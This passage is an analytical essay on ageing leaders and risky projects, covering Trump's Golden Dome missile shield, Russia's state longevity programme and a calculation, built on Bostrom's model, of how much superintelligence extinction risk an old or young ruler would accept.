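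The refusal did less lasting harm than it seemed to at the time. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition of a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December. SDI lasted until 1993 and cost about $30 billion. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Announces Plan For Golden Dome, Led By Space Force General* recounts, the network of defences Reagan had promised never appeared.

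### Trump and the Golden Dome

Trump ordered plans for a national missile shield on 27 January 2025, a week into his second term. In *Remarks on United States Missile Defense and an Exchange With Reporters* on 20 May, Trump (2025) put the total cost at about $175 billion and said the system should be fully operational "before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029. He promised a success rate close to 100 percent and said he would complete the job Reagan had started.

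The deadline is the best evidence that Trump wanted Golden Dome as a legacy. When a reporter asked whether military commanders had requested the system, Trump answered, "I suggested it". At the same event, Senator Jim Banks told him that it would be "an even bigger legacy" than the Space Force, the military branch created in his first term. Banks is an ally, so his remark is better evidence of what he thought Trump would enjoy hearing than of why Trump wanted the system.

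The timing is less helpful, because no rival's triumph comparable to the Soviet Union's came just before the order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, justified it by pointing to rivals' new missiles and space weapons, a danger that had been growing for years. Trump had set out similar principles in a 2019 speech, when he was 72, so his ambition predates his late seventies. No private record comparable to Kennedy's tapes or Reagan's diary is public.

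The White House has asked Congress to exempt Golden Dome and a planned battleship from the limits of the next stopgap budget, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Of the two projects, only the battleship carries Trump's name, and that name is a clearer sign of a wish for personal credit than anything in the missile shield's design.

### The price and the first stage

Guetlein has since raised the official estimate to $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Enterprise Institute study that put the cost at $3.6 trillion.

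Most of the CBO's total is for interceptors in orbit. They would have to hit a missile during its first three to five minutes of flight, so they must circle close to the Earth, where each one is within reach of a given launch site only briefly. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), engaging ten missiles launched at almost the same time would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. Atmospheric drag would bring them down in about five years, so nearly 1,600 would need replacing every year.

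The first 7,800 satellites alone would cost about $172 billion, almost all of Trump's original price. That is $17 billion for each missile the system could engage, plus about $3.5 billion a year for replacements. If the number of satellites has to grow in proportion to the number of missiles, an attacker could add a missile for a small fraction of what it would cost to defend against it. Wilkins cites an estimate from a 2025 American Physical Society report that stopping one modern solid-fuelled missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors, about twice the CBO's figure.

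Guetlein says that outsiders have misunderstood the design. But the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on the design. The two estimates may also be for different systems. In September Guetlein said that a first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing equipment to defend against a small hostile state or a surprise strike on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as lasers. Trump's order had called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China.

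The Pentagon can therefore meet a version of Trump's deadline by delivering much less than he promised. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) gives summer 2028 as the target for the first working capability, but the rest is not due until Trump would be 89.

By November 2026 Golden Dome had committed all of the nearly $25 billion it received from the previous year's tax and spending law. Its first large tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Officials say the command system passed but have released few details. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to start in 2027.

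Money is now the more immediate problem. For 2027 the administration asked for $17.5 billion, but nearly 98 percent of that depended on a special budget bill that the Senate can pass with Republican votes alone. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, says such a bill is now unlikely. In August Guetlein warned that "there is no Golden Dome" unless Congress prioritizes funding (Novelly, 2026). In November the Senate's defence appropriators instead offered $9.4 billion through the regular budget, on top of about $400 million already requested there. They said relying on one-time money threatened the project's success and asked for an independent cost estimate.

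Haste may explain this method of funding, because a party-line bill can provide money quickly. Another possible reason is that it left more room in the regular defence budget. But such a bill is a poor way to fund a programme that will run until at least 2035. Congress has until 11 December to pass a budget or another stopgap, and the White House wants any stopgap to allow $5 billion more for Golden Dome, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

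### Would it make nuclear war less likely?

Supporters of a limited shield argue that it would take away an enemy's option of a small attack. An enemy might fire a few missiles at American leaders, or threaten to, hoping the United States would back down rather than destroy a whole country in return. If a shield can stop a few missiles, the enemy must fire many or none, and firing many invites full retaliation.

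America's opponents fear what Andropov feared, that the United States could strike first and use a shield to stop the missiles that survived. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing. China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller, so a first strike would leave it with fewer missiles to send through the shield. Russia had already developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a long-range nuclear torpedo, which Vladimir Putin presented in 2018 as an answer to American defences.

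The CBO thinks Golden Dome might deter small attacks but could lead a major power to plan larger ones, according to Chomsky in *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the CBO calls the overall strategic effect unclear because it depends on how adversaries respond.

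How rivals respond depends largely on whether they believe the shield will stay limited. A promise about the first stage is unlikely to reassure Chinese planners, because missiles they order now would still be in service when the second stage is due. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited both superpowers' defences from 1972 until the United States left it in 2002. Trump's claim of near-perfect protection is also dangerous, because a president who believed it might take risks they would otherwise avoid.

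### Age, budgets and boldness

The table compares the cost of the three projects with the size of the American economy at the time. Apollo's costs run from 1961 to 1972.

| | Apollo | SDI | Golden Dome |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's age at the announcement | 43 | 72 | 78 |
| Completion date first promised | End of 1969 | None | January 2029 |
| Latest the president could have left office | January 1969 | January 1989 | January 2029 |
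| First official price | $20–40 billion | About $26 billion for five years of research | $175 billion |
| Cost or latest estimate | About $25 billion | About $30 billion | $185 billion (Pentagon) or $1.2 trillion (CBO) |
| Average yearly cost as a share of the economy | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.06% or 0.2% |

Kennedy, the youngest man ever elected president, made a commitment at least as bold as Trump's. Apollo took about four times as large a share of the economy as Golden Dome would at its official price, and slightly more than it would at the CBO's estimate. Kennedy also set a public deadline that NASA might easily have missed. These cases do not show that youth makes presidents bold, since Kennedy had turned down a larger Apollo programme just before Gagarin's flight, but they also give little support to the idea that old age produces grand projects.

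Congress limited all three projects. It cut NASA's 1964 budget from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested to $5.1 billion, but kept providing enough money for the Moon landing. It went further with SDI, giving Reagan less than he asked for, such as about $2.75 billion of the $3.7 billion he wanted for 1986, and later barring tests that would have violated the usual reading of the missile-defence treaty. No treaty restrains Golden Dome, so Congress can limit it mainly through funding.

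Expert review helped most when the experts knew the details and the managers could act on their advice. Mueller ran the programme he was reviewing, so he could change its test flights at once. The physicists who studied SDI had access to classified research but could only advise. The CBO has had no access to Golden Dome's design and no power over it.

Trump's promised date is weak evidence about the effect of his age, because his term and his life expectancy are both short. At ordinary American death rates, a man of 78 has about a four in five chance of living another three and a half years, and somewhat less than an even chance of living another ten. A man of that age might well want the shield by 2029, but a 50-year-old president in his final term might want the same.

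## Russia's state programme to slow ageing

Russia has a state programme that includes research on slowing ageing. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2024, when he was 71. Press reports have since put its cost at $26 billion, but that figure is probably for a different programme. Donald Trump promised to finish Golden Dome while he is still president, but a ruler who expects to stay in office until he dies could instead try to live long enough to see such a project finished.

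### The conversation in Beijing

On 3 September 2025, Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, walked with Kim Jong Un to watch a military parade in Beijing. A microphone on Chinese state television's live broadcast caught part of their conversation, according to *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025), a Reuters report in the Oman Observer.

Xi began by remarking on being 70 these days. His interpreter relayed it to Putin in Russian with a line from a Tang dynasty poem about how few people used to reach that age, according to The Standard's *Open mic caught Xi, Putin discussing immortality* (2025). Putin's interpreter then said that human organs could be "continuously transplanted", letting people become younger and "even achieve immortality", as The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025) reports. Xi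 replied that some people predict a lifespan of 150 years this century, according to a social media post quoted by Proto Thema. Much of what the public heard came from interpreters, so the exact wording should not carry much weight.

Putin later confirmed the conversation and said modern medicine gives people hope of longer, healthier lives, according to Al Jazeera's *Putin and Xi caught on hot mic talking about living to 150*. Xi does not appear to have commented publicly. Chinese state television withdrew the licence for the footage, and Reuters deleted its video and asked its clients to do the same, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025).

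The exchange would be a curiosity if Putin's government were not already paying for research on replacement organs.

### How the project began

Putin announced a national project called New Health Preservation Technologies at a technology forum on 14 February 2024. National projects are the Russian government's main development programmes, with budgets and targets up to 2030. Tatyana Golikova, a deputy prime minister, presented this one in May 2024 and chaired the first meeting of its committee, according to GxP News' *The government held its first meeting* (2025).

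Two outlets banned by the Russian authorities jointly investigated where the idea came from. Their findings appear in Meduza's *Who wants to live forever?* (2024) and Reiter, Titov and Panyushkin's *Bridges, Roads, Education -- Immortality! Russia's Newest National Project* (2024). A source close to the Kremlin told the reporters that Mikhail Kovalchuk, "who's obsessed with immortality", had brought the idea to the president. Two other sources also named him as the likely lobbyist. In June 2024 the health ministry wrote to research institutes asking for proposals on cell ageing, the brain, the immune system and organ printing. One doctor said the deadline seemed to have been the day before, and that national projects normally begin with meetings and public discussion. A source at a Moscow hospital blamed "the whims of an aging Politburo".

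These sources are anonymous, but their accounts fit Kovalchuk's public role. He is an 80-year-old physicist who runs the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, and oversees the state's genetics programme. His brother Yuri is a banker and an old friend of Putin's. Kovalchuk's scientific judgement is open to question, since he warned Russian senators in 2015 that the West was moving towards creating "servant humans" with limited self-awareness.

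Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist reported to be Putin's elder daughter, works in the same genetics programme. In October 2026 she promoted a possible anti-ageing pill on Russian television, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus. Ynet reports that in November she presented a plan for people to live first to 85 or 90 and later beyond the limits of biology.

### What the scientists are working on

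Only part of the project concerns ageing. An official description divides it into five programmes. One builds facilities for clinical research, and another tests new drugs and devices, starting with treatments for cancer, heart disease and other conditions. A third covers brain disorders and organ printing. The fourth is meant to introduce five new technologies to slow cell ageing and ways to measure "biological age", an estimate of how worn a person's body is compared with the bodies of others born in the same year. The last pays for Russian factories to make medicines and devices that the country now imports.

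The most advanced claim came in April 2026, when Denis Sekirinsky, a deputy science minister, announced that scientists were developing a gene therapy to slow the ageing of cells. It would block RAGE, a cell-surface receptor that helps trigger inflammation. The government plans to start production between 2028 and 2030, according to LatestLY's *Russia Developing World’s 1st Anti-Aging Vaccine*.

Russian scientists are trying to make replacement organs in two ways. One is bioprinting, in which a machine builds up tissue from living cells layer by layer. A Russian company printed human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland in space in 2018, and in December 2023 doctors at a Moscow military hospital printed "skin" directly onto a patient's wound. A kidney or liver is much harder to print than cartilage, because it needs a dense network of blood vessels to keep its cells alive. The other method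 is to grow organs for people inside small pigs. The scientists hope to be able to replace human organs by about 2030, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima.

The Kurchatov Institute and a surgical research centre have also created a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that the institute keeps more than 7,000 monkeys of 22 species, and that scientists are examining the brains and blood vessels of animals aged from 18 to over 30. This research may show how ageing differs between individuals, but testing whether a treatment lengthens a monkey's life could take decades. Two American studies of restricted diets in monkeys, which began in the 1980s, took more than 20 years to produce survival results, and those results conflicted.

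Putin's longevity programme is not an AI programme. AI does not appear in the official description of the project or in the ministry's request for proposals, though individual laboratories may use it to analyse data or search for drugs, as many do elsewhere.

### Where the $26 billion comes from

The *Wall Street Journal* article calls New Health Preservation Technologies a $26 billion initiative, and by October 2026 Focus was reporting $28 billion. But the draft federal budget for 2027–2029 gives the project 17.954 billion roubles, or about €192 million, according to 15min's *192 mln. eurų*.

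The larger figure almost certainly belongs to another national project with a similar name, Long and Active Life. Its passport, the document that sets out its targets and funding, gives a total of 2.05 trillion roubles for 2025–2030, or $26 billion at 79 roubles to the dollar. LatestLY also cites a budget of 2 trillion roubles and describes the anti-ageing drug as part of a wider effort to modernize health care. It converts the sum to $21.6 billion, so exchange rates may explain some of the variation between press reports.

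Long and Active Life mostly funds ordinary medicine. Cancer care receives 840 billion roubles and local clinics 713 billion, together about three-quarters of the total. The rest goes to heart disease, diabetes, hepatitis C, rehabilitation, emergency care and similar services. None of the 11 programmes in Long and Active Life is for research on slowing ageing.

| What the money is for | Period | Roubles | Dollars, at 79 roubles |
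|---|---|---|---|
| New Health Preservation Technologies | 2027–2029 | 18 billion | $0.23 billion |
| Long and Active Life, draft budget | 2027–2029 | 561 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Long and Active Life, passport | 2025–2030 | 2.05 trillion | $26 billion |
| All national projects | 2027–2029 | 19 trillion | $240 billion |
| All health care | 2027–2029 | 29 trillion | $370 billion |

The other budget figures come from ПРАЙМ's *На нацпроект "Продолжительная и активная жизнь" выделят 561 миллиард рублей* (2026), Митрофанов's *Бюджет‑2027* (2026) and РИА Новости's *Минфин рассказал о финансировании здравоохранения в 2027-2029 годах* (2026). New Health Preservation Technologies would receive less than 0.1 percent of the money for national projects, and only some of that is for work on ageing.

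The 18 billion roubles may leave out related spending by the Kurchatov Institute, which has its own budget, and by Rosatom, the state nuclear company, which works on organ printing. The figure also excludes 2025 and 2026. But the omitted spending is unlikely to close the gap. www1.ru's *Почти 400 миллиардов рублей направят на научные разработки по новым нацпроектам* (2024) reports 380 billion roubles for research across nine technology projects, including this one. Even if ageing had received all of it, the total would be less than $5 billion.

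### What a man of 74 could expect

Vorontsova's first goal does not require a breakthrough. At average US death rates, a 74-year-old man has a slightly better than even chance of reaching 85 and about a one in four chance of reaching 90. Putin probably has better odds because he has excellent medical care and does not smoke. He would have to live until 2102 to reach 150.

New organs would help only if he needed them. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) makes the main objection that ageing affects the whole body, so replacing one organ after another leaves the rest to decline. Surgeons cannot replace the brain. Transplant patients usually take immune-suppressing drugs that raise their risk of infection and cancer, and each operation is more dangerous for an old man than for a young one.

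A drug that slowed ageing throughout the body would be more useful, but its benefit to someone already old could be modest. In adults the yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. Halving that risk for a man of 80 would therefore give him about the same remaining life expectancy as a man of 72, which is four or five years longer at American death rates. No existing drug comes close to halving the death rate of healthy old people. If the RAGE therapy is ready on schedule, Putin will be between 75 and 78 by then. Doctors would then need years of follow-up to learn whether it lengthens life.

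A researcher interviewed by HSE, a Moscow university, thought average life expectancy was unlikely to reach 120 in the coming decades. Alexander Ostrovsky, who founded the company that printed the thyroid gland and left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, told the *Wall Street Journal* that without publications "there are no real results". He suspects that scientists seek funding by telling Putin what he wants to hear. Ostrovsky has reason to be bitter, because he sold his company under pressure, but the newspaper also found little peer-reviewed work from the programme in major international journals. Mikhail Batin, a Russian longevity campaigner who has moved to the United States, told Meduza that Putin "is running out of time".

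The project's success target is also hard to believe. By 2030, half of its research is supposed to lead to a new drug, device or other medical technology in use, but worldwide only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

### A larger promise from Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia promised far more money for research on ageing. The Hevolution Foundation, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, said in 2022 that it could spend up to $1 billion a year. By early 2025 it had committed about $400 million to researchers and companies, about 13 percent of the $3 billion it could have spent from 2022 to 2024 at that rate. Payments would have been lower still, because research grants usually pay out over several years.

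Even so, Hevolution committed an average of about $130 million a year, while the draft budget for Russia's whole project was about $75 million a year. The Saudi crown prince was 36 when the foundation announced its plans. His father was 86, too old to benefit from research that would take decades. Private investors in the field include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who is 41. An interest in longer life is therefore weak evidence that someone expects to die soon.

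Large spending does not reveal a ruler's motive either. The US National Institute on Aging has a budget of more than $4 billion a year, much of it for Alzheimer's disease, and few people would attribute that to a president's fear of death.

### The official aim and Putin's own

Russia has good reasons to want its people to live longer. In 2024 it recorded about 600,000 more deaths than births. Life expectancy was 73.4 years in 2023, and the government wants to raise it to 78 by 2030 and 81 by 2036. Men live to about 68 on average, compared with 76 in the United States. Olga Tkacheva, who directs a Russian research centre on ageing, points out that 24 percent of the population is already over 60. Better health in old age would reduce the cost of caring for older people and let more of them work.

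This explains Long and Active Life, which Putin announced in February 2024 as a way to raise life expectancy, according to TASS. It explains gene therapy and printed organs less well. A treatment that gave five extra years to 1 percent of Russians would raise the average by only 18 days. Many Russian men die in middle age, so treating heart disease and reducing drinking would raise it more. Experts cited in Conzett's *Putin will 150 Jahre alt werden* (2026) also doubt that spectacular research is the right way to lengthen Russian lives.

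The government says New Health Preservation Technologies will save 175,000 lives by 2030. About 1.8 million Russians die each year, so that would be under 2 percent of deaths over six years. Meduza put Russian military deaths in Ukraine at over 120,000 when it published its investigation in September 2024. If the government were mainly concerned with the size of the population, it could have saved more men by ending the war.

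The aim of replacing imports better explains most of the project. Western sanctions have made foreign drugs and equipment harder to get, and the main targets for 2030 include making 40 percent of medical devices and 80 percent of strategically important drugs in Russia. None of the seven main targets in the official description measures how long people live or how fast they age.

Putin's own hopes could still explain why anti-ageing research is in the project at all. He has been interested in such treatments for years. In 2018, at 65, he recommended a freezing chamber to the Austrian chancellor, Sebastian Kurz. He also gave a high state award to Vladimir Khavinson, a scientist who died in 2024 at 77. Khavinson sold anti-ageing treatments made from calf tissue and said he wanted to prolong the life of a leader whose departure would cause a crisis. But Kovalchuk's enthusiasm is at least as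 well documented as Putin's, and he runs an institute that benefits from the funding. Putin may have done little more than agree to a friend's proposal.

If Putin hopes this research will extend his life, he has risked very little for it. Russia budgeted about 13 trillion roubles for defence in 2026, so the project's planned yearly budget equals about four hours of military spending. A failed gene therapy could harm patients, and the money might be wasted, but neither would endanger Russia or Putin's rule. The project is therefore no evidence that he would risk catastrophe to live longer, and if it worked, the extra years might give him more reason to be patient. The hurried letters and the 2028 production date suggest impatience, but both could be the work of officials trying to please him.

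## How much AI risk would an ageing ruler accept? A calculation

Russia's research on slowing ageing puts very little at risk. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, might offer an old ruler much more, because it could greatly speed up medical research. But its makers might lose control of it, and everyone could die, including the ruler. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated what risk of that outcome would be worth taking for people who want to live as long as possible. With a few changes, his model can give a figure for an ageing ruler.

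### Bostrom's model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive will eventually die.

In the simplest version, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the chance of failure is *P*, launching raises life expectancy when

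(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy. Bostrom does not conclude that such a risk is acceptable, and told one critic that it would be highly misleading to say so. Most of his paper is about how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

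Bostrom writes that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, because they may not live to see a later one. He adds that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer to go more slowly. Young people also love their parents and grandparents, so he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out across a population. They would not cancel out for a ruler of 75, whose parents are probably dead.

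### An old ruler and a young one

Two hypothetical rulers care only about how long they live, and each can launch superintelligence whenever he likes. The old ruler has an average of 12.5 years left, about as many as an American man of 73. The young one has 40, about as many as a man in his late thirties. Bostrom assumes that a person's mortality hazard stays constant until the launch. The hazard is then one divided by the average years left, which is 8 percent a year for the old ruler and 2.5 percent for the young one.

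If the choice is now or never, the old ruler should accept any risk below 99.1 percent and the young one any risk below 97.1 percent. Age hardly matters, because 1,400 years is much longer than either 12.5 or 40.

Age matters far more if rulers can delay the launch. Safety research lowers the risk over time, but an old ruler is less likely to live long enough to benefit. Let *m* be a ruler's mortality hazard, *s* the rate at which the risk falls and *L* his life expectancy after a successful launch. A short delay of *d* years has three effects on him.

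1. He gains *d* years of ordinary life before he takes the gamble.

2. The risk falls by *sP* × *d*, which adds *sPL* × *d* years to his life expectancy.

3. He may die during the delay, with probability *m* × *d*, and miss a launch that would have given him (1 − *P*)*L* years on average.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains are larger than the loss:

1 + *sPL* > *m*(1 − *P*)*L*.

Solving for *P* gives the risk at which waiting stops paying:

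*P* = (*m* − 1/*L*) / (*m* + *s*).

He should wait while the risk is above this limit and launch once it is below. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies the same limit. If *s* is zero, waiting achieves nothing and the formula gives the now-or-never answer.

| Life expectancy after success | Rate at which the risk falls, per year | Old ruler's limit | Young ruler's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
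| 1,400 years | 0 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | 1% | 88% | 69% |
| 1,400 years | 10% | 44% | 19% |
| 1,400 years | 50% | 14% | 5% |
| 60 years | 0 | 79% | 33% |
| 60 years | 10% | 35% | 7% |

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls at 10 percent a year. With 1,400 years to gain, the old ruler would wait about 15 months and the young one about nine and a half years.

A larger prize would barely change this. Even if success brought endless life, the limits at 10 percent would be 44 and 20 percent, because a ruler who wants to live forever also has more to lose from a failed launch. The speed of safety research matters much more. Bostrom expects this research to be fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. If the risk started at 20 percent and fell by 90 percent a year during that period, the old ruler would wait nine months and the young one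 15 months. So even a selfish old ruler would have reason to pause before using a finished system.

### Real death rates

Assuming a constant hazard makes the old ruler seem more hurried than he should be. An American man of 73 has about a 3 percent chance of dying within a year, not 8 percent, though the risk rises with age. A man in his late thirties has about a 0.3 percent chance. What a ruler loses by a short delay depends on his risk of dying during it, so the formula should use these figures. If the risk of catastrophe falls at 10 percent a year and there are 1,400 years to gain, the old ruler would accept a risk of up to about 23 percent today, and the young one up to about 2 percent.

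If each man's mortality rate then doubled every eight years and the risk of catastrophe started at 50 percent, the old ruler would wait about five years and the young one about 16. Both would wait longer than in the simpler model, and the gap between them would be wider.

A fatal illness would matter much more than old age. A ruler whose doctors give him two years to live has a hazard of about 50 percent a year, which would raise his limit to 83 percent. But he might not know he was dying, as happened with the Shah of Iran.

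### Discounting, caution and economic growth

The remaining calculations again use the constant hazards of 8 and 2.5 percent. Unless stated otherwise, they also assume that the risk falls at 10 percent a year and that success brings 1,400 years.

People may care less about distant years even if they expect to live through them. One of Bostrom's versions discounts each further year by 3 percent. This lowers the two rulers' limits from 44 and 19 percent to 38 and 16 percent. It has a larger effect on the now-or-never limits, which fall to 72 and 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. With this discount, a ruler's age would matter even if he could not wait.

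Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a life rises more slowly than its length. Under his middle estimate, a person would accept the coin flip only if winning multiplied their remaining years by more than about two and a half. Together with discounting, this aversion to risk lowers the now-or-never limits to 61 percent for the old ruler and 35 percent for the young one.

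Faster economic growth is a weaker reason to accept AI risk than a longer life. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) examines when a society should continue developing AI that could bring rapid growth but could also cause extinction. The working-paper version (Jones 2023) assumes that AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth about as much as the one before, society should accept a risk of up to 35 percent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, the limit is 4.9 percent, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1 percent.

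If AI also halves death rates, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain does not shrink as people get richer.

Jones also finds that rich people should be less willing to gamble for growth than poor ones. Most rulers already live in great comfort, so a longer life is one of the few personal benefits that AI could add. A ruler might still want growth to make his country more powerful, a motive that Jones's model does not include. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, supports Jones's result on growth. If extra income quickly loses its value as people get richer, a planner acting for everyone's benefit should accept very little extinction risk, however fast the economy would grow.

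### Heirs and legacy

If a ruler dies, his children, his country and his reputation can survive him. Human extinction would end all three. Suppose he values their survival as much as *V* years of his own life, and expects them to be safe if he dies before launching. His limit becomes

*P* = (*m* − 1/*L*) / (*m* + *s*) × *L* / (*L* + *V*).

If a ruler values what he leaves behind as much as the 1,400 years he could gain, both limits halve, to 22 percent for the old ruler and 10 percent for the young one. An old ruler who cares this much is almost as cautious as a selfish young one. The effect is stronger when the medical gain is modest. If success gives a ruler only 60 years and he values what he leaves behind at 200 years, the limit falls from 35 to 8 percent for the old ruler and from 7 to 1.5 percent for the young one.

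*V* is hard to estimate for a real person. A man with 12.5 years left who would die for his children values their survival at more than 12.5 years of his own life, but he might not give up a chance of 1,400 years for them.

The legacy motive could also make a ruler hurry. Bostrom mentions glory as a reason some people might want to speed up the technology, and a ruler who wants the credit for launching it has to do so before he dies. The credit adds to his prize, but this makes little difference if he already expects 1,400 years. If he expects only 60 years and values the credit as much as another 60 years, his limit rises from 35 to 40 percent if he is old and from 7 to 13 percent if he is young.

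*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies how the risks of individual death and human extinction affect people's patience. A purely selfish person treats the two risks alike, since either event would end his life. For someone who cares equally about every member of his family line, births can make up for deaths. If the family stays the same size, only the risk of extinction gives him a reason to discount the future.

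With a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, a selfish old ruler would discount next year by about 9 percent and a selfish young one by about 3.5 percent. If they cared about their dynasties in this way, both would discount it by 1 percent, regardless of age. Real people are probably somewhere in between. Growiec and Prettner get an intermediate result when they count only the survival of a person's genes, because a child inherits half of them.

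Their main conclusion, however, is that people who come to believe that extinction is likely should become more impatient. This gives them less reason to invest in preventing it, unless they believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk.

Suppose a ruler thinks a foreign rival's AI has a 2 percent chance each year of killing everyone until he launches his own system, which would remove the danger if it worked. The highest risk a selfish ruler would accept from launching then rises from 44 to 50 percent if he is old and from 19 to 31 percent if he is young. The rival changes the young ruler's decision more because he was in less danger to begin with.

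### Staying in power

A ruler may care more about his years in power than his years alive. Suppose he counts only his years in power and has a 5 percent chance of losing office each year, about the rate Geddes and colleagues found for kings. If that chance stays the same after the launch, he can expect to rule for only about 20 more years, so a very long life is worth much less to him. The limits fall to 34 percent for the old ruler and 14 percent for the young one.

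If a ruler thinks superintelligence would make his rule permanent, the limits rise to 56 and 42 percent, and the young ruler's more than doubles. The hope of permanent power could lead a 40-year-old dictator to accept nearly as much risk as a selfish old man who wants only to live longer.

AI could also threaten his position. Soldiers and police might become less important than the engineers who control the system, and he could be killed if he lost power. Suppose a launch that is safe for humanity still has a 50 percent chance of killing him, which is equivalent to halving *L*. If he could gain 1,400 years, this makes little difference. If he could gain only 60, the old ruler's limit falls from 35 to 26 percent, and the young ruler should not launch at any level of risk, since he already expects to live for 40 years. The formula leaves out the possibility that either man might use a delay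 to bring the engineers under his control.

The calculation assumes that one ruler decides when to launch. No ruler has that much control today, because companies build the leading systems and neither Xi Jinping nor Donald Trump can stop the other's country from launching first.

### How better medicine would make a ruler more patient

An old ruler has less reason to hurry if ordinary medicine can keep him alive while he waits. If new treatments halved his hazard to 4 percent, his limit would fall from 44 to 28 percent. If they lowered it to 2.5 percent, he would be as patient as the young ruler.

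He might not have to wait for the treatment to arrive. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense for them to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, because they would be less likely to die during that delay than during ten years at current death rates.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is, though it could change his answer considerably. Bostrom agreed that progress in the field would justify a slower timetable, but said it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would favour making any pause as late as possible. This is plausible, but without an estimate it is hard to say how much an old ruler would gain by waiting for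 better medicine.

### Objections to counting only people alive now

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations and for considering people's well-being instead of what they want. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, although he cites no survey. He also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

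The objection about consent is especially serious when one ruler makes the decision. Suppose the risk is 30 percent. The old ruler would launch at once, while a person with 40 years left would do better to wait about four years, until the risk had fallen to 19 percent. The ruler would be exposing everyone to a level of risk that makes sense for someone his age. Some LessWrong readers also worried that only the rich and powerful would get the longer lives. That would not discourage a ruler, who could expect to be among the first to get them.

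The researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on a very small chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he treats the interests of existing people as only one part of a fuller moral view, and that he thinks it useful to work out the implications of each part separately. He also said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live in the distant future. His reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means the result cannot justify a launch by itself.

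Another reader calculated how long people would wait if they cared somewhat about future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a selfish person with 40 years left would wait eight months and expect to live for about 1,120 years. If he were willing to give up a tenth of those expected years for later generations, he would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent.

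The same generosity would reduce the risk much less if the ruler were old. A selfish old ruler would launch immediately. One who gave up a tenth of his life expectancy would wait only about two years, and the risk would still be about 16 percent. Each year of delay is a bigger sacrifice for him than for a young ruler, so he would have to care more about the future to be equally careful.

One critic described Bostrom's perspective as that of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". That description is unfair, because the average person in the paper has 40 years left, but it is close to the selfish old ruler in this calculation. Few real rulers fit it. Putin and Trump both have children, and the Gulf monarchs expect their families to rule after them.

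### Do older people want faster AI?

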